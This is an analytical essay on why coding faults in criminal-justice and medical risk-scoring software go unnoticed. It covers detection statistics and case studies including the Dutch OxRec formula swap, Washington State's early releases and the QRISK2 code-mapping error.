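Suppose a research team writes a heart-risk formula that handles ex-smokers correctly. A software company then rewrites it for doctors' computers and makes the ex-smoker mistake. The researchers validate the formula by running their own program on old records with known outcomes, and publish a good AUC and good calibration. Those figures are correct for the researchers' program. The company quotes them to its customers, but nobody runs the company's copy on the same records. Something similar happened with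 OxRec. Researchers validated it on Dutch data in a study published in 2019, while probation officers were using a faulty copy.

The outcomes that could expose the mistake arrive late. A ten-year heart risk takes ten years to check fully, and OxRec's forecasts take two. By then the company may have updated its software several times. A single bad outcome is also weak evidence of a bug. If the bug cuts an ex-smoker's score from 12% to 7% and he has a heart attack, his doctor has no reason to blame the software, because about 7 in 100 people with a correct score of 7% will also have one.

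The wrong scores also look plausible. Someone would notice a score of 700% on the first day, but 7% looks ordinary. In simulations by the Dutch inspectorate, the defects in OxRec changed the estimated chance of a new offence by only about five or six percentage points on average.

Finally, each user sees only a few of the affected cases. Suppose a doctor uses diagnostic software on 200 patients a year, and it is normally correct for 90% of them. Suppose also that a bug affects 2% of patients and cuts the software's accuracy for them to 50%. She would expect about 20 wrong results a year without the bug and between 21 and 22 with it. Even if she learned every outcome, she couldn't distinguish the increase from an unlucky year.

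Many users don't learn how their cases turn out. Dutch probation officers, for example, often never find out whether the people they assessed reoffended, and the probation services see the algorithm partly as a way to give officers that feedback. If the score is faulty, officers who adjust their judgement to match it will gradually get worse at noticing that it is wrong.

### Outcomes that never arrive

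When prisoners are refused parole, no one can observe what they would have done if released. Lakkaraju and four colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), and Laqueur and Copus faced it in New York.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the problem with an example from a small-loans company. D'Amour could check whether borrowers had repaid loans that a loan officer had approved and the software would have refused, but couldn't check the loans that the software would have approved and the officer had refused, because they were never made.

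When some outcomes are missing, a tester can generally give only a range for an algorithm's failure rate. Suppose an algorithm would release 300 prisoners. The parole board released 180 of them, and police later rearrested 27. The board refused the other 120, so the records can't show whether they would have been rearrested. If none would have been, the algorithm's failure rate is 27 out of 300, or 9%. If all would have been, it is 147 out of 300, or 49%.

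Researchers can narrow the range because some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the people whom the most lenient judges released, since their outcomes are known. They then remove those whom the algorithm rates as riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge, and compare the failure rates. This works best when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and it gives no information about people whom even the lenient judges kept in jail. The problem remains unsolved in general. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only partial answers when the judge saw something that isn't in the data. Its exact answers require the assumption that, roughly, the recorded facts account for who was released.

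Because some outcomes are missing, parole agencies are more likely to discover bugs that made them too lenient, and hospitals are more likely to discover bugs that caused false alarms. If a bug makes parole scores too low, the board may release some dangerous people, and when the police arrest one of them, someone may ask why his score was so low. If a bug makes scores too high, the people it affects stay in prison, where they can't show that they would not have reoffended. In medicine, a patient whose score is too high usually gets a scan or a biopsy, which shows that she is healthy. A patient whose score is too low usually gets no further tests, and her disease may go unrecorded until she has symptoms.

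Retraining the model on newer records doesn't remove the problem, because those records also cover only some of the people. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on such records estimates something narrower than its designers intended. In bail cases, it estimates how likely a defendant is to offend if he is the sort of person a judge would release.

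### What an accuracy test can detect

Suppose that testers avoid all these problems. They have the deployed copy, 1,000 random cases and every outcome. The software is right in 90% of cases when it works properly, but a bug affects 2% of cases and cuts its accuracy in those to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin. Its overall accuracy is then

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% = 88.2% + 1.0% = 89.2%.

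The bug has lowered overall accuracy by only 0.8 points, and chance alone moves the result of a 1,000-case test by about that much. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 points, for a system that is right 90% of the time. About a third of tests of software without a bug would miss the true figure by more than that, so a result of 89.2% would give testers little reason to suspect a bug. They would need roughly 11,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and they would also have to know in advance that the right figure was 90%.

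The testers could detect the bug much more easily by looking at the affected group separately. About 20 of the 1,000 cases would belong to it, and the software would be right in about 10 of those instead of the expected 18. If the software were 90% accurate for this group, it would do this badly in fewer than one in 100,000 such tests. So accuracy tests can expose a hidden bug even in a fairly small sample, if the testers break the results down by the right group. They would probably check ex-smokers, but they are less likely to check people who quit within the past year and whose records came from one particular laboratory. Bugs in data mapping often affect groups as odd as that.

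### The rule of three

A stricter test checks the arithmetic instead of the outcomes. For each case, testers compare the software's score with the score the formula should give, and count any difference as a failure. They don't have to wait ten years to see who has a heart attack, and they can use patients or prisoners whose outcomes nobody will ever know.

Suppose they check 3,000 random cases and find no failures. If the software fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it handles one case correctly is 1 − p, and the chance that it handles n cases in a row correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. By the usual convention, they set the chance of a clean result at 5% and solve for p:

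(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. For 3,000 cases that is 1 in 1,000. If the true failure rate were any higher, testers would see no failures in 3,000 cases less than 5% of the time. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than about 1 in 1,000, but not that there are none. A health service that used the software on a million patients a year could still give wrong scores to almost 1,000 of them.

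Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations. A surgeon with 60 operations and no deaths has shown only that the risk is probably below 3/60, or 5%.

The rule depends on the test cases being a random sample of the cases the software will handle. If all 3,000 come from one hospital, they provide little evidence of how the software will perform at another hospital that records smoking differently. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the same program can be much more reliable for some users than for others, and that there was no known way to convert a result from one setting to another.

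### How far more testing helps

Long use without failure is less reassuring than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After one year without failure, a program has a 1/2 chance of running for another year without failing and a 1/11 chance of running for another ten.

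Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures was about 289 units after 40 failures and about 1,054 after 130. Reliability improved less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

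*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, testers running one copy in real time would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that nobody could establish this level of reliability by testing.

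This result applies much less to risk scores than to flight software, though people sometimes use it to suggest that testing can never establish much about important software. Flight software has to respond ten or more times a second, so a ten-hour flight gives it hundreds of thousands of chances to fail. A computer might calculate a parole score only once a year for each prisoner, and each calculation takes a fraction of a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could check a system that handles one input a month to the same standard in 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. By the rule of three, showing that a risk score is wrong in fewer than one case in a million would take 3 million test cases without an error, or about three and a half days at that speed.

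It is hard to know the right answer for each of the 3 million cases. If a person needed five minutes to work out each score by hand, all of them would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. The practical alternative is to have another programmer write a second version of the software and compare the two. This will catch a mistyped weight unless both programmers made the same mistake.

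Comparing separately written programs is less good at catching misunderstandings. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of the same program and ran them on a million inputs. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini suggest one reason is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one programmer mishandles an input, another is more likely to mishandle it too. If two programmers misread "ex-smoker" in the same way, their programs will give the same wrong answers.

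### Reading the code and proving it correct

These limits apply to testing software from the outside, by feeding in cases and checking the outputs. Someone who reads the code can find a fault in an afternoon that random cases might not trigger for years. An inspector who compares the weights in the code with those in the published paper will see a wrong one, however few people it affects. That is how the Dutch inspectorate discovered that OxRec had a weight of 0.512 where the paper had 0.571.

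A proof can show more about a program than reading its code can. A programmer writes an exact mathematical description of what the program should do, then proves, usually with the help of other software, that the program does it for every possible input. A test of 3,000 cases covers only those 3,000. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argued that software that lives depend on needs this kind of mathematical checking, and that engineers must design it simply enough to be checked this way.

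In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that proof might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but thought no such problems yet existed. Proof tools have improved greatly since then, and a formula with a dozen inputs is much easier to prove correct than the control software of an airliner.

Their other objection, which is harder to overcome, is that a proof shows that a program matches a description, and the description may be wrong. If the description wrongly defines an ex-smoker as anyone who has stopped smoking, a flawless proof will still confirm that the program follows that definition. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the description with what the researchers did and with what clinics record.

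Inspectors also have less to check against when the model is a large neural network, such as one that reads mammograms. It may have millions of weights set by training, and no published formula specifies what any of them should be. Inspectors can check that the deployed weights are identical to the ones the researchers tested. They can also read the ordinary code around the network, which loads the image, adjusts its brightness and attaches the result to a patient's record. Mistakes in this code can be just as harmful, and a person can find them by reading it.

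## Hidden bugs found in parole and prison-release software

From 2018 to 2025, Dutch probation officers used a version of OxRec that never gave the percentage its designers intended. An officer saw every result before it went into a report, and prosecutors and judges read the reports, but no one discovered the fault until government inspectors compared the program with the published formula. American prison systems have had similar failures. A victim's family noticed the mistake in one case and the prisoner noticed it in another, but officials either took years to correct it or never did.

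### What OxRec calculates

Researchers at the University of Oxford built OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism) in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Three Dutch probation organisations advise prosecutors, courts and the prison service on how likely someone is to reoffend and which conditions, such as treatment or a ban on entering an area, would reduce the risk. From 2018 their officers had to complete OxRec every time they prepared such advice. They completed it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

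The officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about the person, and the software converts the weighted total into the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two. Each weight added to the total multiplies the rate of reoffending. In the formula for violent offences, drug misuse adds 0.4117, which multiplies the rate by e^0.4117, or about 1.5. Being a woman subtracts 1.364, which cuts the rate to about a quarter.

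The software also classes a person's risk of any new offence within two years as low if the chance is below 30%, medium if it is 30% to 49%, and high if it is 50% or more. It automatically adds both the percentage and the category to the officer's report.

### Three mistakes in the code

The Dutch justice inspectorate examined OxRec between January and October 2025, in its first investigation of algorithms. Its staff read the program code, the design document and the record of earlier versions. The inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, lists three coding faults, all present since OxRec launched in 2018.

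OxRec has one formula for people who have been in detention and another for people who haven't, and the programmers had swapped them. The software therefore overestimated the risk for people who had not been in detention and underestimated it for those who had. The swap was probably the most harmful of the faults. The inspectors found much smaller errors in the scores for violent offences, which they attributed to the two formulas for violence being more alike.

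The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as if they had never been detained. The swap happened to cancel out this error. For example, a man detained for four months should have had the detainees' formula. The software classed him as never detained, but because the formulas were swapped, it still applied the detainees' formula. If a programmer had corrected only the swap, people like him would have been given the wrong formula.

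The remaining fault was a wrong weight for drug misuse in the formula that predicts any new offence, 0.512 instead of 0.571. Drug misuse therefore multiplied the rate of reoffending by 1.67 instead of 1.77. In a standard model of this type, a drug user whose chance of reoffending should have been 40% would have scored about 38%, which is still medium risk. One whose chance should have been 51% would have scored about 49% and dropped from high risk to medium.

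Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the mistakes arose when the tool was built into the local system and that the original developers had no part in that work.

OxRec's formulas and weights appeared in a scientific journal, and the inspectors found references to its scores in 97 published court judgments. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that its use of a neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, and a member of parliament questioned the government about it. A 2021 study by researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam examined, among other things, how much the score influenced officers. This scrutiny covered the tool's design and use, but apparently nobody checked whether the installed program matched the published formula. The three probation organisations had no one in overall charge of their algorithms, and their software tests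 were too limited to catch the mistakes.

### How many scores were wrong

The inspectorate's press release, reproduced in Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, says that risk was wrongly assessed in about a quarter of recommendations. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) says the system was wrong 20% of the time. Both figures seem to come from a computer simulation, which doesn't support either claim about real cases.

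According to an annex to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the inspectors listed every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the score for each combination twice, once as the researchers intended and once as the probation software did, and compared the results.

| Category given by the software | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
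| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

So about 21% of the categories for any new offence were wrong. That figure is a share of the possible combinations of answers, and the annex describes no weighting for how common each combination is. A combination that fits thousands of people counts the same as one that fits nobody. Half of the combinations presumably describe women, for instance, although most people in the criminal justice system are men. The share of real people in the wrong category could therefore be higher or lower than 21%.

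This also casts some doubt on the main claim in the news coverage, that OxRec mostly underestimated risk. In the simulation, the chance of a new offence was too low for 75% of combinations. However, three of the four possible answers about time in detention are six months or longer. If the inspectors included each answer equally often, about three-quarters of the combinations describe people detained for that long, whose risk the swap reduced. Officers also used OxRec for suspects and for convicted people who had never been detained, and the swap made these people's scores too high. Overestimates may therefore have been much more common in practice than in the simulation.

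The probation organisations have collected data from real cases since 2018. If the original answers still exist, recalculating the scores with the correct formula would give a much better estimate.

### Errors that did not come from the code

The simulation also combined the coding faults with two design decisions, each of which dropped a factor that the original OxRec used. The Dutch version leaves out migration background because using it could be discriminatory, and severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because the Dutch records that researchers used to validate the tool didn't include it.

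The Dutch version of the formula leaves out migration background and severe mental illness, which in effect gives everyone the same value for each. It gives everyone 30.75% of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. It treats everyone as having no severe mental illness, so it underestimates the risk of people who have one. The inspectors argued that the probation organisations should have had all the weights re-estimated without the two variables, since each weight depends on which other variables are in the formula.

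These are model errors, because the program did what people had decided it should do. The inspectors calculated the combined effect of these errors and the coding faults, so nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the 21% would remain if only the code had been wrong.

OxRec was developed in Sweden, which causes further problems that correct code wouldn't solve. When researchers tested it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, it greatly overestimated their risk, so they scaled everyone's result down. Its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. Eleven of the 13 questions were also defined differently in the two countries. The Swedish data counted someone as working if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. The researchers published these differences and warned that they might have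 made the predictions worse, so the mismatch wasn't a hidden bug. The 21% doesn't include any of these problems, because the inspectors treated the rescaled Swedish formula as correct.

### What the officers did with the scores

Officers could choose a different category from OxRec's if they gave reasons. In 2023 and 2024 their final judgement matched its category in 78% of cases, so they departed from it roughly 9,600 times a year. The score's influence is hard to determine, because officers had already looked at many of the same facts and would often have reached the same category without it. It is also not known whether they departed from it more often when its category was wrong.

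Officers agreed with the results of the sex-offence tools, in which the inspectors found no coding faults, 82% of the time. The tools and the cases differ, but the similar agreement rates give little sign that officers were especially suspicious of the faulty score. If officers used OxRec as often in earlier years as in 2023 and 2024, they reviewed roughly 300,000 scores before the inspectors arrived, and none of those reviews exposed the swap.

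Probation officers' training did little to encourage them to look for errors. It taught them that OxRec should support their judgement and that they were free to disagree with it. But a podcast from the probation service's training academy also said their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. If OxRec rated someone low risk and the officer thought medium, the podcast said, the officer could check whether the percentage was only a point or two short of medium and adjust their professional judgement accordingly. The wrong drug weight alone could move a score by that much.

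The inspectors interviewed five officers. Some said that the score counted as much as their own assessment, left them with less to think through and justify, and sometimes settled doubtful cases. Others said they still had to give full reasons and could disagree with the score. The Amsterdam researchers found that OxRec and criminal history influenced officers' final judgements the most, and that for violent reoffending the OxRec score had the most influence.

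The software showed officers the result and immediately prompted them for their final judgement. It didn't show them the weights, so an officer surprised by a high score couldn't see which answers had produced it. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* also criticises the training for not teaching officers enough about how OxRec works to judge when it might be unreliable.

### The pause of February 2026

The inspectors warned the probation organisations in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the government's response to the inspectors' report, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The response mentions a few other corrections without listing them, so it is unclear whether the organisations also corrected the six-month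 rule.

In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange with a member of parliament, the junior justice minister, Van Bruggen, later explained that the pause took so long to start because officers first needed new working arrangements to keep up the quality of their advice. While the faulty algorithm is suspended, officers estimate risk from interviews, records and a structured questionnaire, with safeguards such as a second officer checking the work.

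The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says it is impossible to establish afterwards whether the faults changed any officer's advice, let alone a court's decision. Officers used their own judgement in each case, and nobody can repeat that judgement with a different score. Human review therefore made the effects of the faults harder to trace. If the score had decided cases by itself, officials with the original answers could have run the correct formula and listed everyone whose result would have changed.

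For the same reason, the lack of identified victims is little evidence that no one was harmed. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), the minister said there were no known cases of people demonstrably receiving an unjustly heavier punishment because of the algorithms. Dutch News reported that Jessica Westerik, director of the largest probation organisation, said she couldn't rule out early releases or longer sentences but thought them very unlikely.

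The organisations plan to bring OxRec back after checking the whole program and investigating whether it discriminates. The *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry in the government's Algorithm Register, last changed four days after the pause began, lists the tool as "in development" and mentions a new Dutch validation. According to the entry, the officer always makes the final choice, but that was also true while the formulas were the wrong way round. The government promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026, but none appears to have come out by early December.

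### PATTERN and US federal time credits

Congress abolished parole for federal crimes committed from November 1987 onwards. The federal prison system instead uses its risk score, PATTERN, to help decide which prisoners can use time credits to leave prison earlier for a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Under the First Step Act of 2018, many prisoners earn these credits by taking part in courses and other approved activities. They must generally be at minimum or low risk to use them, although a warden can approve some exceptions. A prisoner who moves from low to medium risk may therefore lose the use of credits he has already earned, while one who moves from medium to high loses much less.

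The Act also requires regular checks of the tool. The National Institute of Justice, the US Department of Justice's research agency, hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to do them. The agency's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* described scoring errors in the version then in use. Correcting them moved 5,130 men across the threshold between low and medium risk.

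The scoring error did not necessarily change the release date of all 5,130 men, because some had committed offences that barred them from using credits and others had few credits to use. But for those who were otherwise eligible, it produced the wrong answer to a question that affected their release. Prison staff had been assessing and reassessing these men for about two years. The consultants had an advantage over the staff because they could check how the tool scored the whole prison population at once.

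### California's automated parole score

In January 2010 California introduced "non-revocable parole" to relieve its crowded prisons. People on it had no parole agent, and the state couldn't send them back to prison for breaking parole conditions, only for a new crime. The state meant it for people unlikely to cause serious harm. It identified them using the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), a program that calculated a score from a person's age, sex and criminal record.

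The state's Office of the Inspector General reviewed the programme and reported in 2011 that the CSRA had given incorrect scores to 23.5% of the people it checked. Much of the problem was missing data. The CSRA took criminal histories from a state database in which nearly half of about 16.4 million arrest records didn't show whether the arrest led to a conviction, so a person with several convictions could look like someone with hardly any. This is partly a problem with the inputs, but a program that treats a missing conviction as no conviction, without flagging it, is also faulty.

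Parole agents screened people's files before the state placed them on non-revocable parole, but many ineligible people got through. The inspectors examined the files of 200 of the 10,134 people on the programme in July 2010 and concluded that 31 should not have been there, including nine at high risk of committing a violent crime. Scaled up to the whole programme, that is about 1,570 ineligible people, 456 of them at high risk of violence. The second figure is very rough because it rests on nine cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 200 to about 850 people. The prison department disputed the findings.

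If the agent reviewing a score relies on the same arrest record as the program, and the conviction is missing from that record, the agent has no additional information to suggest that it exists. The agent could find the conviction in the court's own records, but checking them takes much longer than reading a score.

### Washington State's early releases

The software that failed in Washington State calculated release dates and made no predictions. Prisoners there can shorten their sentences through good behaviour, but not certain extra time, such as the years a court adds because the offender used a weapon. In 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that the Department of Corrections had to give prisoners credit for good behaviour in county jails. The department reprogrammed its computers, and the new code gave too much credit to people with extra time on their sentences.

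The error lasted more than 13 years and, by the state's estimate, led to the early release of as many as 3,200 people. Half of them left prison at least 49 days early. Officials linked two deaths in 2015 to men who should still have been in prison at the time.

In December 2012 the family of a stabbing victim learned when the attacker was due for release, worked out the date by hand, and told the department that it was about to release him too early. Staff checked his sentence and agreed. They also realised that the mistake affected other prisoners, and asked the state attorney general's office for advice. A lawyer there told them to correct this man's date but said they didn't need to recalculate the others by hand and could wait for a software repair.

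The department put off the repair 16 times. In December 2015, after a new head of information technology drew attention to the problem, Governor Jay Inslee made it public and ordered the department to check release dates by hand until the software was working. Two former federal prosecutors, Robert Westinghouse and Carl Blackstone, investigated for the governor and traced the delay to a series of failures by people who knew about the problem.

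The bug was hidden for ten years, then known but left in use for three more. The family's success was also partly due to the fact that anyone with the sentence and the rules can work out the correct release date. A Dutch officer had no independent way to tell that a 35% chance of reoffending should have been 40%. Yet even after staff confirmed the error, they corrected only one man's date, so no one else received the benefit expected under the hidden-bug argument.

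### Glenn Rodríguez's COMPAS form

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described Glenn Rodríguez's case in two 2017 articles, *Code of Silence* in the *Washington Monthly* and *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* in the *New York Times*. Rodríguez was in prison in New York for taking part, at age 16, in a robbery in which a man died. By 2016 he had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, but the parole board refused to release him, citing a high score from COMPAS.

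Rodríguez found a mistake in his assessment. The form asked whether he appeared to have notable disciplinary problems, and the person who completed it had answered yes, although Rodríguez had stayed out of trouble for years. COMPAS may have processed that answer exactly as its makers intended, so this was a wrong input rather than a hidden bug. It affected him as a bug would have, and it was at least as hard to correct.

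Because the formula is secret, he couldn't show how much the answer mattered. He also couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. When he returned to the board in 2017, he had the same score and had to argue for release despite it. The board granted him parole, and he left prison that May.

The reviewers eventually looked past a misleading score, as critics of automation hope reviewers will. They could have done so in 2016, when they had his record and could ask him about it. Under Louisiana's rule, he would have had no board to persuade. But a procedure for correcting the form might have freed him sooner than a second hearing did, and it wouldn't have depended on the board's willingness to disregard the score.

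All five cases became public because somebody investigated or wrote about them. Reviewers may catch other faults within days, and those faults would rarely leave a public record.

| System | Fault | Duration | Effect | Human review | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxRec, Netherlands | Swapped formulas, wrong rule for short detentions, wrong drug weight | 2018 to 2025 for the swap | Wrong category for 21% of input combinations, including the effect of omitted variables; real cases unknown | Officer judged every case and could depart with reasons | Justice inspectorate, by reading the code |
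| PATTERN, US federal prisons | Scoring errors | About two years | 5,130 men moved across the low-medium threshold after correction | Prison staff assessed prisoners; wardens could approve some exceptions | Consultants in a required review |
| CSRA, California | Scores that relied on incomplete conviction records | Found in cases from 2010 | 23.5% of checked scores wrong | Parole agents screened files | State inspector general |
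| Release dates, Washington State | Too much credit for good behaviour | 2002 to 2015 | Up to 3,200 early releases | Staff generally relied on the computed date | A victim's family, in 2012 |
| COMPAS, Glenn Rodríguez | Wrong answer on the form (an input error) | At least 2016 to 2017 | Parole refused once, with the score as a reason | Parole board heard him twice | Rodríguez himself |

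## Hidden bugs found in medical diagnosis and risk software

From 2009 to 2016, thousands of family doctors (GPs) in England used a copy of the QRISK heart-risk formula that misread some of their patients' records. As with OxRec, the mistake was in the copy, not in the formula itself. Doctors saw the scores before acting on them, but no published account credits a doctor with finding the fault.

### How a coding mistake changed heart-risk scores

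The version in use at the time was QRISK2, from a company called ClinRisk. Another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, the records system used by about 2,600 practices. That was about a third of GP surgeries in England, according to BBC News' *Statins alert over IT glitch in heart risk tool*.

Practices store each diagnosis as a code. QRISK2 used a set of codes called Read 2 and SystmOne used one called CTV3, so the software needed a table that matched the codes in one set to their equivalents in the other. TPP said in Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) that the calculator had lacked some codes before it went into SystmOne, and that the matching then introduced further errors.

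The official statements don't list the affected codes, so this example is invented. A woman has rheumatoid arthritis, which raises a QRISK2 score, but her doctor recorded it under a code missing from the table, so the calculator treats her as not having the disease. If arthritis multiplies the estimated risk by about 1.4, her score is 8% instead of 11%. If the table instead wrongly matched a code to arthritis, a similar patient without the disease would score 11% instead of 8%.

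The treatment threshold determines whether those three points matter. Until 2014, national guidance recommended statins at a risk of 20%, so the woman's doctor would not have offered her one with either score. The guidance then lowered the threshold to the current 10%, and the same mistake could now prevent her from being offered one. The lower threshold made the unchanged program dangerous to a different group of patients. The score also affected treatment for mildly raised blood pressure, for which doctors were supposed to offer drugs if the ten-year risk was above 20%.

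The fault affected only some uses of the calculator. NHS England explained it in a June 2016 letter to practices, which the GP magazine Pulse reprinted as *In full*. Scores could be wrong if SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record, or if a practice used the scores to search its records for people at high risk. A doctor who cleared the form and typed in the details got the correct score, as did anyone who used the QRISK2 website.

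### Seven years of scores on doctors' screens

NHS England's letter says that TPP identified the errors in April 2016 but doesn't say how. Someone may have suspected a problem earlier. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* quotes GP leaders as saying that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months. TPP alerted practices to the scale of the error on 29 April. In May the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical software, ordered the company to disable the calculator. TPP had a corrected version ready in June, after outside validation. A puzzled GP's complaint to TPP may have prompted the discovery, but there is no public evidence of one.

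TPP put the number of affected patients at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 per practice. That seems to be the number whose records needed review, which is not quite the same as the number with wrong scores. Some of these patients may have had a higher score in 2016 mainly because they were older, and others may have had a slightly wrong score that made no difference to their treatment.

In a practice with five doctors, 100 patients over seven years is about three per doctor per year. NHS England's tests suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small. A doctor would have had to notice about three slightly wrong percentages among all the scores she saw in a year, without knowing the correct ones.

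The doctor did have one good chance to catch the mistake. She could edit the calculator's fields, so if she knew that her patient had arthritis, she could probably have seen that the arthritis field was blank. Perhaps some doctors noticed this, corrected the field and went on with the appointment, which would have helped those patients but left the fault in place for everyone else.

Retyping everything would have been a better check, but it takes time. A more accurate formula, QRISK3, has existed since 2018, but most GPs can use it only by entering 22 pieces of information on a website. Pulse's *Ongoing QRISK calculator saga impacting patient safety and GP workload, BMA warns* reported that in 2023/24 doctors still used the built-in QRISK2 for 92% of their risk scores, or about 8 million. Since doctors rarely retype a record to use a better formula, they are unlikely to do so just to check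 a formula they trust.

GPs reviewed only the scores that came up in consultations and the patients whom the software picked out when practices searched their records for people at high risk. If the fault made a patient's score too low, his name didn't come up in the search, and no doctor had any reason to look at him.

The case is therefore strong evidence against relying on reviewers to notice small, plausible errors, but much weaker evidence about large errors, which a doctor might have noticed in the first week.

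It is also unclear how much harm the fault did. The MHRA (2016) called the overall risk to patients low, and TPP said that in most cases the error would not have changed the treatment. Neither estimated how many heart attacks or strokes resulted. Grant Ingrams, a GP who spoke for the profession on computing, told Pulse that there was "potential harm both ways", since some people had gone without statins they needed and others might have had side effects from statins they didn't need.

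TPP repeatedly described the calculator as "an advisory tool". This is accurate, but it suggests that final responsibility lay with the doctor. William Beeby, another GP representative, answered that it was "the tool we've been told to use". National guidance recommended QRISK2, and a doctor who ignored it would have needed a reason.

### Reviewing the patients afterwards

After TPP corrected the calculator, GPs had to find out which patients needed different treatment. NHS England told them to start with patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. They were then to review patients not on statins whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%, followed by patients on statins whose score had fallen below 10%.

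The new scores used each patient's current details, so they couldn't show what the old score should have been. If a man scored 9% in 2011 and 12% in 2016, the difference might be due to the bug or to his being five years older. It was even harder to work out the correct score for patients already on statins, because the drug had lowered the cholesterol reading used in the new score. NHS England advised telling these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score, and letting them choose between staying on the drug and trying without it.

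That summer, about half of practices had not yet opened their lists of affected patients, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven't begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. In early 2017, health officials began using money from TPP to pay practices £6.50 for each affected patient they reviewed, under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017). Even if practices had claimed for all 270,000 people, the bill would have been under £1.8 million. That is little for reviewing seven years of doubtful scores, but it may have been more than testing the code table properly in 2009 would have cost.

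### The breast-screening failure

On 2 May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, told Parliament that a "computer algorithm failure" dating back to 2009 had stopped about 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 from being invited to their final breast screening. He said up to 270 women might have had their lives shortened. A month later he reduced that estimate to fewer than 75 (Digital Health, *Hunt reveals revised breast cancer IT scandal figures*). The estimated number of women affected also fell, first to 174,000 and then to 122,000, according to the National Audit Office (2019), which checks government spending.

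By December the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which Hunt had commissioned, had also rejected the main explanation. It concluded that the computers had broadly worked as designed and that most of the women had not missed anything.

The screening programme invites women every three years, in batches by GP practice and year of birth. A woman first invited at 49 gets her seventh and last invitation at 67, while a woman in another area may get her first at 52 and her last at 70. The programme had worked like this since the late 1980s, though nobody had written down exactly what "up to 70" meant.

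In November 2013 officials wrote a new specification for the service. One sentence called for women to be screened again within 36 months of their last screening "until they reach the age of 71". On that wording, a woman last screened at 67 was due another screening at 70. The review found no sign that anyone had meant to change the policy, and nobody changed the software or told the screening units to do anything differently. When Public Health England, the agency that oversaw the programme, later compared the records with the specification, the computers appeared to have been leaving women out for years. About 117,000 of the roughly 196,000 women on its list of those apparently missed were there only because of that sentence, which the agency had applied even to women who were due for screening before it was written.

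Whether this was a bug depends on what counts as the intended behaviour. If the 2013 sentence was the standard, the software was wrong from the day the sentence took effect. The review favoured the view that the sentence was the mistake and that the software was right, because it did what the screening programme had set out to do for 25 years. There was good reason for this view, since the invitation letters still gave 70 as the age when screening stopped.

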